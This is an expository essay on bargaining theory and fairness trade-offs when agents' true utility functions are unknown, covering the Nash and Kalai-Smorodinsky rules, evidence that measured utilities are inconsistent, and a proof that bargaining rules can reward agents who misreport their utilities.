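# Fairness trade-offs between agents whose true utility functions are unknown

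## Utility functions, bargaining and what counts as a fairness trade-off

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies agents who can all do better by cooperating but disagree about how to cooperate. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the typical example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union during the accession process. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Both sides prefer accession at any tariff to that result, but the country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one.

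A fairness trade-off is a choice like this one, where one agent's gain is another's loss and the decision depends on a fairness standard. The standard might be an even split of the benefit, the largest total benefit, or something subtler. Applying any of these standards requires knowing how much each side benefits from each tariff, which is usually represented by a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. In practice, the other party or an arbitrator knows these functions only roughly.

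### Utility from choices between gambles

The order in which an agent ranks outcomes is not enough to tell how much more it likes one than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She may think Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and her ranking would be the same. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure these differences, taking up an idea that Frank Ramsey had in 1926. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and to Amsterdam if she loses. If she is indifferent between them when her chance of winning is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4, the expected value of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

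The same procedure assigns a number to every other outcome, and we can then use these numbers to calculate the agent's utility for gambles that weren't part of the measurement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with an example. An agent likes bananas best and coconuts least. It considers a strawberry as good as a chance *s* of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), and an apple as good as a chance *a* of a banana. If the agent is offered a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple, we can replace each fruit with the gamble it considers equally good, which gives an overall chance of 0.5*s* + 0.5*a* of a banana. The utility of the toss is therefore the average of the two fruits' utilities, which is its expected utility.

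This works only if the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness). If it holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it holds A at least as good as C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function *u*, which is its utility function. The values of *u* summarise the agent's choices and do not measure its pleasure.

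They also contain two arbitrary picks. Nothing about the traveller made Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. Had the scale run from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and the new function would have been 4*u* + 1. In general, if *u* describes an agent, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The reason is short: for every gamble, the expected value of *au* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, so the gamble that came out ahead before still comes out ahead. The agent makes exactly the same choices under both descriptions. The constant *b* moves the zero point and the multiplier *a* changes the unit. What survives any such change is the spacing, with Bangkok three quarters of the way up. (Whether one agent's units can be set against another's is a separate question.)

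In the tariff case, let *t* be the tariff, running from 0 to 1, and let the Union's utility be 1 − *t*. Suppose the country's utility is either *t* or √*t*. Both functions rank higher tariffs above lower ones, but they value gambles differently. A country with utility *t* would need a sure tariff of at least 1/2 to give up an even chance of 0 or 1, while one with utility √*t* would accept a sure 1/4, because √(1/4) = 1/2. Economists call the second country more risk-averse, and this difference affects the tariff it gets.

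### The frontier and the disagreement point

The modern theory starts with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash chose a utility function for each of the two agents and plotted every possible agreement as a point whose coordinates are the two utilities. These points make up the feasible set. Agreements may include lotteries (a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin), so if two points belong to the set, the straight line between them does too.

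The disagreement point, *d*, is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. Either agent can bring about *d* alone by refusing, whereas every other point needs the consent of both, so neither has a reason to accept less than it would get at *d*. Nash chose each agent's utility function so that *d* had the value zero, which fixes the constant *b* but leaves the multiplier *a* free.

The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no agent can gain unless another loses. From any outcome off the frontier, some change helps at least one agent and hurts nobody, so approving it requires no theory of fairness. Moving from failed talks to accession is such a change, and so is replacing a deal that might collapse with one that carries no such risk and leaves both sides better off. Once accession is certain, only the tariff can vary, and every tariff lies on the frontier, so choosing among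 tariffs involves a fairness trade-off.

A bargaining rule is a function that picks one outcome given the agents' utilities and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will end up with, which is how Nash meant his, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make. A fairness trade-off calls for the second reading, although the mathematics is the same for both. On either reading, two negotiations with the same feasible set of utilities and the same disagreement point get the same answer, even if one is about tariffs and the other about who keeps the house. Some critics, including John Roemer, have objected to this.

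### Four bargaining rules

Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two agents' utilities at an outcome, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. Agent 1's gain is then *u*₁ − *d*₁. The Nash rule looks at the outcomes that leave neither agent below its disagreement utility and

maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Each good has a utility for each of them, and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of its goods. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to Bill, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

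Nash proved that maximizing the product of the agents' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions he thought reasonable. The outcome must lie on the frontier. If the bargaining problem is symmetrical between the agents, they must gain equally. Rescaling an agent's utility function must not change the agreement. Removing agreements other than the chosen one must not change the result. By the third condition, we can rescale both functions so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can now have *u*₁ + *u*₂ greater than 2, since otherwise some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set with the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2 as its edge. In the larger set, the first two conditions force the answer (1, 1). Removing the extra agreements gives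 back the original set, and by the last condition the answer is still (1, 1).

That last condition is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four axioms and arrived at a different rule. In place of Nash's condition on striking out agreements they required that when new agreements become possible, and the best the other agent could hope for stays the same, an agent must not end up worse off. The Nash rule can violate this. Let *m*₁ be the most agent 1 could get while agent 2 still gets at least *d*₂, and define *m*₂ likewise. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes the fraction as large as the feasible set allows:

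(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂).

Bill's best possible gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5. Nash's swap gives Bill 67% of his maximum and Jack 59%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 62% by adding a lottery to the same swap, in which Jack has about a 14% chance of keeping the knife.

The equal-gains rule, which many authors call egalitarian, drops the fractions and compares the gains themselves. It picks the highest feasible point at which

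*u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂.

This rule comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, where it is the equal-gains case of a family of rules that keep the agents' gains in a fixed proportion. Its attraction is that no agent ever loses when new agreements become possible, which neither of the two earlier rules guarantees. Under this rule, Bill and Jack each gain 6.75, and Jack now keeps the knife seven times out of eight.

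The fourth rule adds the utilities up. The weighted sum

maximises *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are positive multipliers, the welfare weights. With equal weights this is the utilitarian rule of the bargaining literature. The disagreement point does not appear in the formula, so the rule can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no deal, unless one limits the choice to outcomes that give everybody at least *d*. The adding has a justification that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a moral ranking of prospects meets the same four conditions as an individual's preferences, and suppose it puts one prospect above another whenever that prospect is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. Then, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, one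 can also build the weights into the units and write a plain sum.

The four rules give different answers when applied to the same facts. The table shows the tariff under each rule when the country's utility is √*t*, first with the Union's utility written as 1 − *t* and then with the same function doubled. The last column shows the gains in Nash's barter. Disagreement counts as zero throughout.

| Rule | Tariff, Union's utility 1 − *t* | Tariff, Union's utility 2(1 − *t*) | Gains of Bill and Jack |
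|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 and 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 | 11.2 and 5.3 |
| Equal gains | 0.38 | 0.61 | 6.75 and 6.75 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.06 | 18 in total; Jack's share can be anything from 0 to 4 |

Kıbrıs works out the first three tariffs in the left-hand column, and the remaining figures follow from the formulas. Doubling the Union's utility function does not change any choice the Union would make, and it leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs unchanged. It does change the other two, because the Union now appears to gain twice as much from every concession. The equal-gains rule raises the tariff from 0.38 to 0.61, and the sum rule lowers it almost to zero. Anyone who uses either of these rules must first choose a scale for each agent's utility, which amounts to deciding how one agent's gains compare with another's.

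Changing the shape of a utility function, however, changes how the agent chooses between gambles. If the country's utility is *t* instead of √*t*, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give a tariff of 1/2, up from 1/3 and 0.38 respectively. The country is more risk-averse with √*t*, and it gets a worse deal under both rules. The economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in two-agent bargaining under either rule, an agent does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. So two countries that rank every tariff in the same order can end up with different tariffs solely because they feel differently about gambles on tariffs, even if nobody has proposed such a gamble.

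### What an oracle is

All four rules require the bargainers' utility functions as inputs. Nash assumed, as an idealisation, that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other." Kıbrıs treats the functions in the tariff case as a matter for empirical study, but invents four pairs of functions rather than carrying out such a study.

An oracle here is a hypothetical source that would do the job of such a study perfectly. It reports any agent's true utility function without error, and nobody can deceive it, including the agent. A utility function is "true" if it fits the choices the agent would actually make, both between gambles and between certain outcomes. For the country, the oracle would report whether utility is *t* or √*t*, which determines whether the Nash tariff is 1/2 or 1/3.

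In computability theory, "oracle" means something else. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes oracles that answer questions about whether a given program returns 1 with a probability above some threshold. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to let players hold consistent beliefs about one another's strategies. These oracles predict what programs do, but they do not certify what agents value. In *Reflective Oracles*, each agent's utility function is given from the start as a lookup table.

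## The argument that only an oracle could settle the trade-off

Suppose that, in the tariff case, the Union cannot tell whether the country's utility is *t* or √*t*, and the country's own officials are not sure either. Then nobody at the table knows which tariff the Nash rule recommends, and it can seem that only an oracle could tell them. The argument comes up in informal discussions of bargaining and has no standard published form, so this version is a reconstruction:

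1. Agents fully resolve a fairness trade-off only if they reach the outcome that the fairness rule picks from their true utility functions.
2. Different utility functions make the rule pick different outcomes.
3. The utility functions available to the agents are inaccurate.
4. Nothing the agents can do among themselves removes the inaccuracy.

Therefore, agents need an oracle to fully resolve a fairness trade-off.

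Researchers who design fair procedures often take premise 1 for granted. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019), for example, assumes that its procedures have access to the agents' true valuation functions, and notes that the literature on cooperative games often assumes the same. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012) comes close to stating the whole argument. It describes a program that divides resources among the parts of a self-managing computer system, and observes that finding the best division "requires full knowledge of the individual utility functions." It then settles for an approximately optimal division, which requires much less knowledge of those functions.

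One can reject premise 1. Someone who thinks a coin toss is fair because both sides had the same chance is judging the procedure, and doesn't need to know either side's utilities. But anyone who defines fairness by one of the four rules from the previous section has accepted premise 1, so for them the argument depends on the other three premises. Premise 2 is too broad, because some changes in a utility function don't change the outcome. The important question is whether the errors agents actually make do change it.

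### Which errors move the outcome

Ann and Ben have to divide one good, such as a sum of money. Ann gets a share *x* and Ben gets 1 − *x*. If they don't agree, neither gets anything, and both count that as zero. Ann's utility is *x* and Ben's is (1 − *x*)ᵃ, where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how Ben feels about gambles. Setting *a* to 1 gives him the same attitude to gambles as the country with utility *t*, and setting it to 1/2 makes him as risk-averse as the country with utility √*t*. (Above 1, Ben enjoys gambling, and the two would do better to toss a coin for the whole good than to split it.)

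The Nash rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*)ᵃ. Giving Ann slightly more raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/*x* and lowers the second at a rate of *a*/(1 − *x*). The product is largest where the two rates are equal, which gives

*x* = 1/(1 + *a*).

If *a* is 1, they each get half. Suppose *a* is 1 but everyone believes it is 1/2. The rule then gives Ann 2/3 and Ben 1/3, so Ben loses a third of his fair share because people think he is more risk-averse than he is. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives Ben too little, but the error is smaller. It equalizes the fraction that each person gets of their best possible gain. Ann's fraction is *x* and Ben's is believed to be √(1 − *x*), so *x*² = 1 − *x*, which gives Ann 0.618 and Ben 0.382.

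Ann could watch Ben choose between shares for years without learning anything about *a*, since he prefers a larger share whatever *a* is. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a mediator can find out, at any proposed outcome, only the direction in which each agent would most like to move. No method that uses this information alone can find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome in every standard bargaining problem. In the paper's example, two agents choose a point *x* between 0 and 1. The first has utility −*x*² and wants to be at 0, and the second has utility −(*x* − 1)² and wants to be at 1. Both rules choose the midpoint. If the first agent's utility is −*x*⁴ instead, it still ranks all the points in the same order and still wants to move towards 0, so the mediator cannot tell the two cases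 apart. But the Nash outcome shifts to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome to about 0.62.

This comes closest to proving the oracle argument, but it covers only what a mediator can learn from preferences between outcomes that are certain. Choices between gambles do reveal *a*. If Ben is indifferent between getting a quarter of the good for certain and a coin toss for all of it, *a* must be 1/2.

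Errors about scale have different effects. Suppose Ben's utility is *k*(1 − *x*) and people are unsure about the multiplier *k*. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still give 1/2, since rescaling a utility function does not affect them. The equal-gains rule sets *x* = *k*(1 − *x*), so *x* = *k*/(1 + *k*), and Ann's share rises smoothly as *k* rises. The unweighted sum is *x* + *k*(1 − *x*), or *k* + (1 − *k*)*x*, which is largest when Ann gets everything if *k* is slightly below 1, and when she gets nothing if *k* is slightly above 1.

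The sum rule's allocation jumps here because both utility functions are straight lines. If Ben's utility is *k*√(1 − *x*), the rule gives him a share of *k*²/4 as long as *k* is below 2. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 1.1 then increases his share only from 0.20 to 0.30, though this is still a large change for a modest error.

The table shows Ben's share under each kind of error. In truth, *a* and *k* are both 1, and Ben gets nothing if there is no deal. The last column shows his share if people wrongly believe he has an alternative worth a fifth of the good.

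| Rule | No error | Believed *a* = 1/2 | Believed *k* = 0.9, then 1.1 | Believed alternative of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Equal gains | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Unweighted sum | any split | 0.25 | 0, 1 | any split |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are sensitive to errors about attitudes to risk and the disagreement point, but not to errors about scale. The equal-gains rule is sensitive to all three. The unweighted sum ignores the disagreement point but is extremely sensitive to scale. An oracle would not help with scale, because it reports what fits Ben's choices, and Ben makes the same choices whatever *k* is.

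### Four sources of inaccuracy

Premise 3 covers four situations. Ben may be wrong about his own utilities. Ann may estimate them badly even if Ben knows them well. Ben may deliberately misreport his utility function. Or he may have no determinate utility function. An oracle would, by definition, resolve the first three, but not the fourth, because there would be no function for it to report.

The simplest evidence that people are unreliable about their own utilities is that they sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent only about 75–85% of the time on average. They attribute such lapses to causes such as limited attention, mood and misreading the question. If each answer is an independent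 draw, 80% consistency means that a person picks the option they really prefer about 89% of the time.

Slips like these can look like preferences. Some studies have found that people with higher cognitive ability are less risk-averse, and others have found the opposite. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* examines the possibility that ability affects how often people make mistakes, and that researchers mistook these errors for risk preferences. In Ben's case, this would mean that someone fitted the wrong *a* to his careless answers.

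Designed agents may also lack access to their own utilities. The essay *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) discusses AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that ranks every possible plan with a built-in utility function. The essay calls such a function a "utility oracle" and argues that building one for a complex goal in a complex environment is incredibly difficult or impossible. An agent without one has to work from an estimate of its own utilities, as Ben does.

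#### Answers that depend on the question

People also give different answers to questions that should be equivalent, which is a harder problem. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) asked 65 economics students in Murcia about living in two states of poor health. In the milder one, a person has some trouble walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety, but can still work or study. The students answered five kinds of question in five sessions at least a week apart.

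In one session, they compared 38 years in this state with a gamble between 38 years in full health and death. The median student was indifferent when the chance of full health was 72%. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the utility of the milder state is therefore 0.72. In another session, both options were gambles with death as the alternative. The median student considered a 35% chance of 38 years in the milder state as good as a 17% chance of 38 years in full health. If the students were maximising expected utility, 0.35 times the utility of the milder state must equal 0.17, so its utility is about 0.49. The largest gap between any two of the five methods was 0.39.

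A gap like the one between 0.72 and 0.49 would make a serious difference to Ann and Ben. Half the good has a utility of 0.71 for Ben if *a* is 1/2 and 0.50 if *a* is 1. So if Ben's answers about the good varied between methods as much as the students' answers about health did, his fair share would appear to be about 1/3 under one method and about 1/2 under the other.

Other researchers had found similar discrepancies. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, compared the two most common ways of measuring utility. People either state the chance of winning that would make a gamble as good as a given sure outcome, or state the sure outcome that would be as good as a given gamble. The first method gave systematically higher utilities. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, reported that the standard methods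 produce utility functions that depend on the probabilities in the questions, and proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles. In 2005, two members of Bleichrodt's team, José Luis Pinto-Prades and José Maria Abellan-Perpiñan, found that the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

The results are mixed. *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results?* compared the same two common methods in interviews about life-years and quality of life, and found no effect of the method on average. This offers limited reassurance, because an average can stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions, and a bargaining rule needs Ben's own utility function rather than a group average.

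In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) used four popular methods to measure the attitudes of 198 students in Innsbruck to risking money. In one, the students collected boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that one box hid a "bomb" that would wipe out their earnings. In the other three, they chose between a lottery and various sure amounts, between pairs of lotteries, and from a menu of six lotteries. Holzmeister and Stefan converted each student's choices into a range for a parameter of risk aversion, which plays the same role as *a* does for Ben. The students' preferences were stable in fewer than half of the comparisons between two methods. Simulated people who chose at random in each task varied by a similar amount. *How to reveal people's preferences*, which studied methods based on lists of choices, also found low consistency between methods,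 and most methods gave substantially different results when repeated within 30 minutes.

#### Error, or no fact to be wrong about

Holzmeister and Stefan give a reason to doubt that these results simply reflect bad measurements of each student's true utility function. After each task, they asked the students to rate how risky their decision had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings tracked the estimates. Students who took more risk in one task than in another seemed to know it. They therefore argue that one cannot simply call the behaviour inconsistent. The students' preferences may have changed, or the tasks may have brought out different preferences. They add that no experiment can test either possibility alone, because a test of whether preferences are stable assumes that the methods are equivalent, and vice versa.

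If the students knowingly treat different kinds of gamble differently, no single *a* fits all of a student's choices, and an oracle asked for the function behind those choices would have none to report.

Prospect theory, a rival account of choice under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities and mind losses more than they value equal gains. Correcting for both effects may yield a more consistent utility function. Bleichrodt and colleagues found significant differences in six to nine of the ten pairwise comparisons between methods when they assumed expected utility, but in only one to four when they used prospect theory with parameters fitted to the data. However, the students don't maximise the expected value of the corrected function. We can call it their true utility function only if we first decide that their treatment of probabilities and losses is a bias to remove and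 not part of what they want, and even a complete record of their choices can't settle that question.

An agent may also lack a utility function because it cannot compare some of its options. This violates completeness, the first of the four conditions for having one. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness, which he considered perhaps the most doubtful condition. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that such an agent can be described by a set of utility functions. It prefers one prospect to another only when the first has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set, and a higher one under at least one function.

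Suppose Ben's set contains every function (1 − *x*)ᵃ with *a* from 1/2 to 1, and someone offers him a choice between 35% of the good for certain and a coin toss for all of it. The sure share has the higher expected utility when *a* = 1/2, and the toss does when *a* = 1, so Ben prefers neither. But he is not indifferent between them. If he were, raising the sure share to 36% would make him choose it, whereas the two functions rank the options differently until the sure share reaches a half. Even if an oracle reported this set without error, the Nash rule would return every division that gives Ben between 1/3 and 1/2 of the good, with no way to choose among them.

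Another difficulty arises if Ben cares about fairness itself. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People's ideas of fairness affect how they play, and a utility function is supposed to cover everything an agent values, so their utilities cannot equal just the money they receive. For Ben, the utility of a third of the good may likewise depend on whether a third is fair. But the bargaining rule uses that utility to determine what is fair, so the definition is circular and may have one consistent solution, several or none.

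#### Estimating another agent's utilities

Ann's estimate of Ben's utilities has all of these problems and some of its own. Gupta and colleagues point out that people often build numerical utilities from judgments that one outcome is better than another, or use a convenient formula as a stand-in for what an agent wants. Both practices roughly preserve the agent's ranking of outcomes but can distort how much better one outcome is than another, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules depend on. Ben can deliberately produce the same distortion by exaggerating. Ann may be unable to tell from the numbers alone whether Ben is lying or someone chose a poor formula.

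### How far the agents can reduce the error

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the source of the error. Random slips are the easiest case. Suppose Ben picks the option he prefers 89% of the time. If Ann asks him the same question five times and takes the majority answer, she will be right about 99% of the time. The hardest questions are those where Ben is nearly indifferent, because his answers are almost random. Those questions also pin down *a* most precisely.

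Chen and Liu developed this idea into a general method. In their model, a person compares the expected utilities of two gambles with some random error, so they usually choose the better gamble, and do so more often when the gap is large. Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and the typical size of the error by finding the values that make the person's recorded answers most likely. They assume that the person prefers more to less and is risk-averse, and that the slope of the utility function never exceeds a known limit. They proved bounds on how far the estimate is likely to be from the true function after a given number of answers. If the gambles meet certain conditions, the estimate converges on the true function as the number of answers grows.

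So for random slips, premise 4 is true only in the narrow sense that no finite number of questions removes the error completely. The agents can make the error as small as they like if they have enough time. This assumes that there is a true function and that the person's errors scatter around it. Chen and Liu ran their numerical tests on a simulated decision-maker, for whom both assumptions hold by construction.

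The Murcia experiment shows what happens when the assumption fails. If one kind of question yields a value of 0.72 for a health state and another yields 0.49, asking each question a thousand times gives two very precise answers that still disagree. To decide between them, the agents need a theory about which method is biased, and the theories that Bleichrodt and colleagues tested only partly explained the differences. Premise 4 is much stronger here. It is also strong for deliberate misreports, because Ben has a reason to repeat the same lie every time. But if Ben has no determinate utility function, there is no inaccuracy to remove, and an oracle would not help him or Ann. The argument then fails at premise 1, which requires choosing an outcome using utilities that do not exist.

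### What it means to fully resolve a trade-off

The conclusion also depends on how strictly one reads "fully resolve." The strictest reading requires, in every case, the exact outcome that the true utilities imply. On this reading, the argument works well when the agents can divide a good as finely as they like, because under the Nash rule any error about *a* changes the split.

The argument works less well when there are only a few options. Suppose Ann and Ben can either split the good equally or give Ann two thirds, without lotteries. Under the Nash rule, the equal split wins whenever *a* is above about 0.71. If the true value is 1, an estimate of 0.75 is badly wrong but still produces the right outcome. A defender of the argument can reply that the agents would not know the outcome was right, because after any finite number of noisy answers there is still some chance that *a* is below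 0.71. But then the oracle would make them certain without improving the outcome, and premise 1 does not require certainty.

On a weaker reading, the outcome only has to be right on average. Even then, errors in opposite directions do not always cancel out. Suppose *a* is 0.75, but people take it to be 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half, so their errors average zero. Under the Nash rule, Ben gets 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. This averages 0.417, while his correct share is 0.429.

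The bias can be larger when the error is in the disagreement point. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) studies a similar case, though its subject is disputes rather than measurement. A divorcing couple can take an argument over a vase to court, where a random ruling moves the disagreement point a small distance ε in any direction. In the paper's main example, player 1 loses about 0.35ε on average under the Nash rule and player 2 gains about 0.17ε. The Nash outcome in this example already gives player 1 the most it can get, so a shift can lower its utility but never raise it. Random errors of the same size in an estimate of the disagreement point would have the same effect. If ε is 0.1, player 1's average loss is about 0.035 under the Nash rule but only about 0.001 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

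Even when errors cancel out on average, this mostly helps agents who bargain many times. If Ben divides one inheritance with Ann and gets a third when he should have had half, it doesn't help him that some other heir got too much.

Under the third reading, the outcome must be within a stated margin of the right one. The argument is much weaker here if the errors are random. Under the Nash rule, misjudging *a* by 0.1 moves Ben's share by about 0.025 if *a* is close to 1, and by between 0.04 and 0.05 if *a* is close to 1/2. If Ann and Ben accept a margin of 0.05, they only need to know *a* to within about 0.1, and bounds like those of Chen and Liu indicate how many questions that takes. Work on self-managing computer systems takes a similar approach. Each part of the system calculates its utility at a few points, which limit the possible shapes of the rest of its utility function, and the program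 then chooses an approximately optimal division. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* adds a reason why a margin can be good enough. An agent who does not care about differences in utility smaller than some amount only needs to work out its valuations to that accuracy.

The agents must also say what the margin measures, since an outcome can be close to the right one by one standard and far from it by another. Suppose that *k* is really 1.05 but people estimate it at 0.95. The unweighted sum should give Ben the whole good, for a total utility of 1.05, but it gives everything to Ann, for a total of 1. The mistake lowers the total, which the rule tries to maximise, by less than 5%, yet it is the largest possible error in shares, because Ben gets nothing instead of everything. The Nash rule has a milder version of the same problem. If *a* is 1 and people believe it is 1/2, the product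 of the two gains falls by only 11%, while Ben loses a third of his share.

All of these margins depend on Ben answering honestly. If he knows that an *a* of 1 gets him half the good and an *a* of 1/2 only a third, he has a reason to answer every question as if *a* were 1, and asking him more questions will only make Ann more confident in the wrong number.

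## Why asking the agents for their utilities fails

Without an oracle, the obvious alternative is to ask the agents for their utilities. Ann and Ben each write down a utility function, and the bargaining rule treats both as true. We have seen that Ben gains under the Nash rule by overstating *a*. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that we can't fix this by finding a better rule. He had earlier proved that any rule that always picks a point on the Pareto frontier and treats the agents symmetrically rewards a liar in some situations.

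### A lie that pays

The proof needs two agents, *x* and *y*, and five possible outcomes. The agents can also agree on lotteries between outcomes. The table gives *x*'s utility first and *y*'s second.

| Outcome | True utilities, case 1 | True utilities, case 2 | Stated utilities after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
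| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Case 1 is symmetric because swapping the agents turns A into C and C into A, and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. B is the only point on the frontier that gives both agents the same utility, so a symmetric rule has to pick it, and each agent gets 0.95.

Now suppose *y* claims that B is worth only 0.4 to it. The last column shows the stated utilities, whose frontier runs from A to B and then from B to C. *y* actually values A at 1 and B at 0.95, so A and every lottery between A and B give it more than 0.95. If the rule picks any of these, *y* gains by lying. A rule that gives *y* no reason to lie must therefore pick B, C, or a lottery between the two.

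Case 2 is also symmetrical, and if *x* and *y* are honest, they get E, worth 0.55 to each. Suppose *x* exaggerates and claims that B is worth 0.95 to it and D 0.6. The stated utilities are then the same as those produced by *y*'s lie in case 1. Since the rule depends only on stated utilities, it must pick the same point in both cases. But *x* truly values B at 0.6 and C at 1, so any point on the stretch from B to C gives it at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.55 it gets by being honest. Whichever stretch the rule picks from, one of the two lies benefits the agent who tells it.

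The four rules from the first section illustrate both possibilities. Suppose disagreement is worth zero to each agent. After *y*'s lie, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules pick the point where the stated utilities are equal, (19/31, 19/31). This is a lottery with a 20/31 chance of B and an 11/31 chance of A, which is truly worth about 0.97 to *y*. By lying, *y* gains less than 0.02, while *x* loses about 0.34, nineteen times as much. The Nash rule picks a lottery with a 5/6 chance of B, which gives *x* 0.79 and *y* a true 0.96. The unweighted sum still picks B, so *y* gains nothing by lying. But the same rule rewards *x* in case 2, where *x* gets 0.6 instead of 0.55 and *y* falls to 0.4.

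Both liars tell the truth about their best and worst outcomes, so putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 would not expose them. Armstrong points out that fixing the disagreement point from outside doesn't help either, because the proof holds wherever that point comes from.

### How much a liar can get

A gain of less than 0.02 might be tolerable, but other lies gain much more. Suppose the tariff negotiators can choose only 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or a lottery between them. The country's utility is *t*, the Union's is 1 − *t*, and disagreement is worth zero to both. If both are honest, the Nash rule picks 0.5.

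The country now claims a utility of −10 for tariffs of 0.1 and 0.5, which would make each far worse for it than staying out, and tells the truth about 0.9. The Nash rule then picks 0.9. The exaggeration has to be large, since if the country claimed a utility of only −1 for the lower tariffs, the rule would choose a lottery with some chance of a lower tariff because the Union gains so much from one.

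According to Armstrong, an agent that knows everyone's preferences can force any outcome that both agents prefer to disagreement under the Nash rule, leaving aside lotteries. It does this by understating its utility for every other outcome until none of them looks acceptable to it. The same lie works under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but the liar must also adjust its stated utility for the outcome it wants until the split looks even. The honest agent may get barely more than it would without a deal and believe that it was treated fairly.

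The claim extends to any rule that uses only stated utilities and a disagreement point. With the honest agent's utility function fixed, an outcome is reachable if the other agent could make the rule pick it by stating some utility function. A liar who knows the honest agent's function can find the reachable outcome it likes best and state a function that leads to it, which proves the claim.

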